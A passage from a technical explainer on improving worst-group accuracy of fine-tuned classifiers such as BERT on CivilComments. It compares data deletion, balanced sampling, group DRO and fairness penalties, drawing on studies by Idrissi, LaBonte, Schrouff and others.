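One of their four datasets, CivilComments, is relevant to a developer building a toxicity classifier. Its training set has about 269,000 online comments, each labelled for whether it mentions any of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or LGBT people. Toxic comments make up 16.4% of those that mention a group, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT. The Just Train Twice method trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first one got wrong.

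| Method | Needs group labels for training | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Sampling labels equally | No | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Deleting until labels are equal | No | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Sampling combinations equally | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Deleting until combinations are equal | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% |
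| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% |

On CivilComments, balancing the combinations of group and label did at least as well as group DRO. Balancing them by deleting comments achieved this with about a fifth of the data. Across the three datasets other than MultiNLI, this kind of deletion averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Deleting examples to balance only the labels did worse than ordinary training.

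MultiNLI is the exception. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there, because the misleading negation words appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs. Cutting every combination to the size of the rarest leaves about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs. Group DRO can adjust for a mild skew without discarding so much data.

The balancing methods also differed in how much they depended on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with little weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with balanced sampling but by only 1.5 points with deletion. The gap is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's results, although two of the four datasets were image datasets. Deletion was also faster, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

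The choice of validation measure mattered even more. Selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the result by 17.2 points with balanced sampling and 10.4 with deletion. A developer who has group labels for only a small set of comments may therefore get better results by using them for validation than for training.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that balanced sampling can fail in ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments with AdamW for 20 passes, balancing only the labels. With either balanced sampling or loss weights, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. Weighted training of BERT can therefore fail well before the 100 passes used in the paraphrase test.

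LaBonte and colleagues blame overfitting to the rare toxic comments. If each pass draws as many comments as the dataset contains, sampling the two labels equally trains BERT on each toxic comment about 88 times over 20 passes, but on each harmless one about 11 times. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to reduce the problem.

LaBonte and colleagues combined two balancing methods. They first deleted harmless comments until there were three for every toxic one, down from about eight, and then sampled the two labels equally. Worst-group accuracy was 77.6%, higher than with deletion, sampling or loss weights alone. They would have chosen the same ratio without group labels, by using accuracy on whichever label the model handled worse. This qualifies Idrissi and colleagues' finding about validation, though only for one method.

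They also disagree with Idrissi's advice never to balance labels by deleting examples. They found that deletion can work, but not when the larger class contains a small minority. In Waterbirds, land birds are the larger class, and only 184 of them are pictured on water. Cutting the class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 56 of those 184 images.

Other work also favours deletion. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), earlier studies found that deleting majority examples could reduce errors on minorities where weighting them more heavily failed, and that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset could produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one.

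But balancing doesn't always matter. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, 2025) varied one group's share of the fine-tuning data from zero to 100% in three image datasets and a version of CivilComments. For some groups, accuracy stayed about the same even when the data contained no examples from them. The share mattered more when the pre-trained model represented the two groups differently.

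When a model's internal representations are fixed, changing the mix of groups has a provably limited effect on accuracy. If, within each label, the two groups' representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the mix can change the accuracy for either group by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. In a preliminary test, a penalty that reduced this difference by about 13% also made accuracy less sensitive to the mix, though the sensitivity was already very small. A suitable penalty might therefore make it less important to collect equal amounts of data from each group. These experiments mainly concern frequency skew, so they don't suggest that a developer can ignore a group that appears mostly in toxic comments.

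Worst-group accuracy isn't a complete measure of social bias. The version of CivilComments that Idrissi and LaBonte used combines eight groups into one attribute, so the score could improve while a problem persists for Muslims or for women.

Reweighting had different results in two studies that measured bias in text classifiers more directly. *The Authors Matter* (2021) examined bias linked to the language of different demographic groups. It reported that data augmentation reduced this bias, while loss weights left it about as large as before. The loss weights may have failed for a reason other than fading. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) combined reweighting with a model that could process text differently for different demographic groups. The combination reduced bias substantially more than leading methods, usually with higher accuracy. However, the model needs the relevant group as an input,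 and a developer may be unable or unwilling to record it.

### When balancing makes a penalty harmful

A targeted penalty can conflict with balancing because the balanced data may contain associations that the original data didn't. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which grows with the difference between the model's outputs for two groups.

In the earlier Amazon reviews example, groups A and B wrote equally well, but joint balancing weighted the reviews so that good ones made up 42% of group A's total and 58% of group B's.

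Suppose the developer adds a penalty on any difference between the groups' average scores, and the model judges reviews only by their quality, as the developer wants. On the original data, half of each group's reviews are good, so the averages are equal and the penalty is zero. On the balanced data, the best such model gives good reviews a 77% probability of being helpful and bad ones 23%. Its average score is about 45% for group A and about 55% for group B, so it incurs a penalty even though it ignores the group.

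The model can close this gap by giving good and bad reviews more similar scores, which makes it less useful. If it can detect which group wrote a review, it can also close the gap by adding points for group A, so that reviews of equal quality get different scores. Either change lowers the penalty but defeats its purpose.

Schrouff and colleagues saw the expected conflict when they fine-tuned BERT on real reviews with artificial groups. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy nearly constant no matter how strongly group and label were correlated in the test data. On jointly balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy depend more on that correlation, and accuracy was lower overall. They recommend using the penalty without balancing for tasks like this, where the text influences the label.

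In their experiments with handwritten digits, the outcome depended heavily on the data. The penalty compared the two groups separately within each label, and all the networks trained on jointly balanced images. In the simplest case, balancing alone worked and the penalty changed little. With entangled signals, where the colour of the noise depended on both digit and group, balancing alone left worst-group accuracy at zero. A moderate penalty improved it markedly, but a very strong one disrupted training.

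On the images with a green cross as a second factor, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy from 55.5% to chance level. The researchers suspect that the network came to rely entirely on the cross. That explanation is uncertain, because the cross's position was also correlated with the colour of the noise, so the penalty should have discouraged the network from using the cross.

A penalty can also equalise errors by making a model fail more often for everyone. On the celebrity photographs, Schrouff and colleagues compared joint balancing with a penalty applied to the original data.

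| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Jointly balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

The penalty almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women, but worst-group accuracy fell to less than half its original level. The network probably learned to rarely predict blond hair for anyone. A developer who judged the penalty only by the difference in error rates would have chosen the model with the lowest worst-group accuracy.
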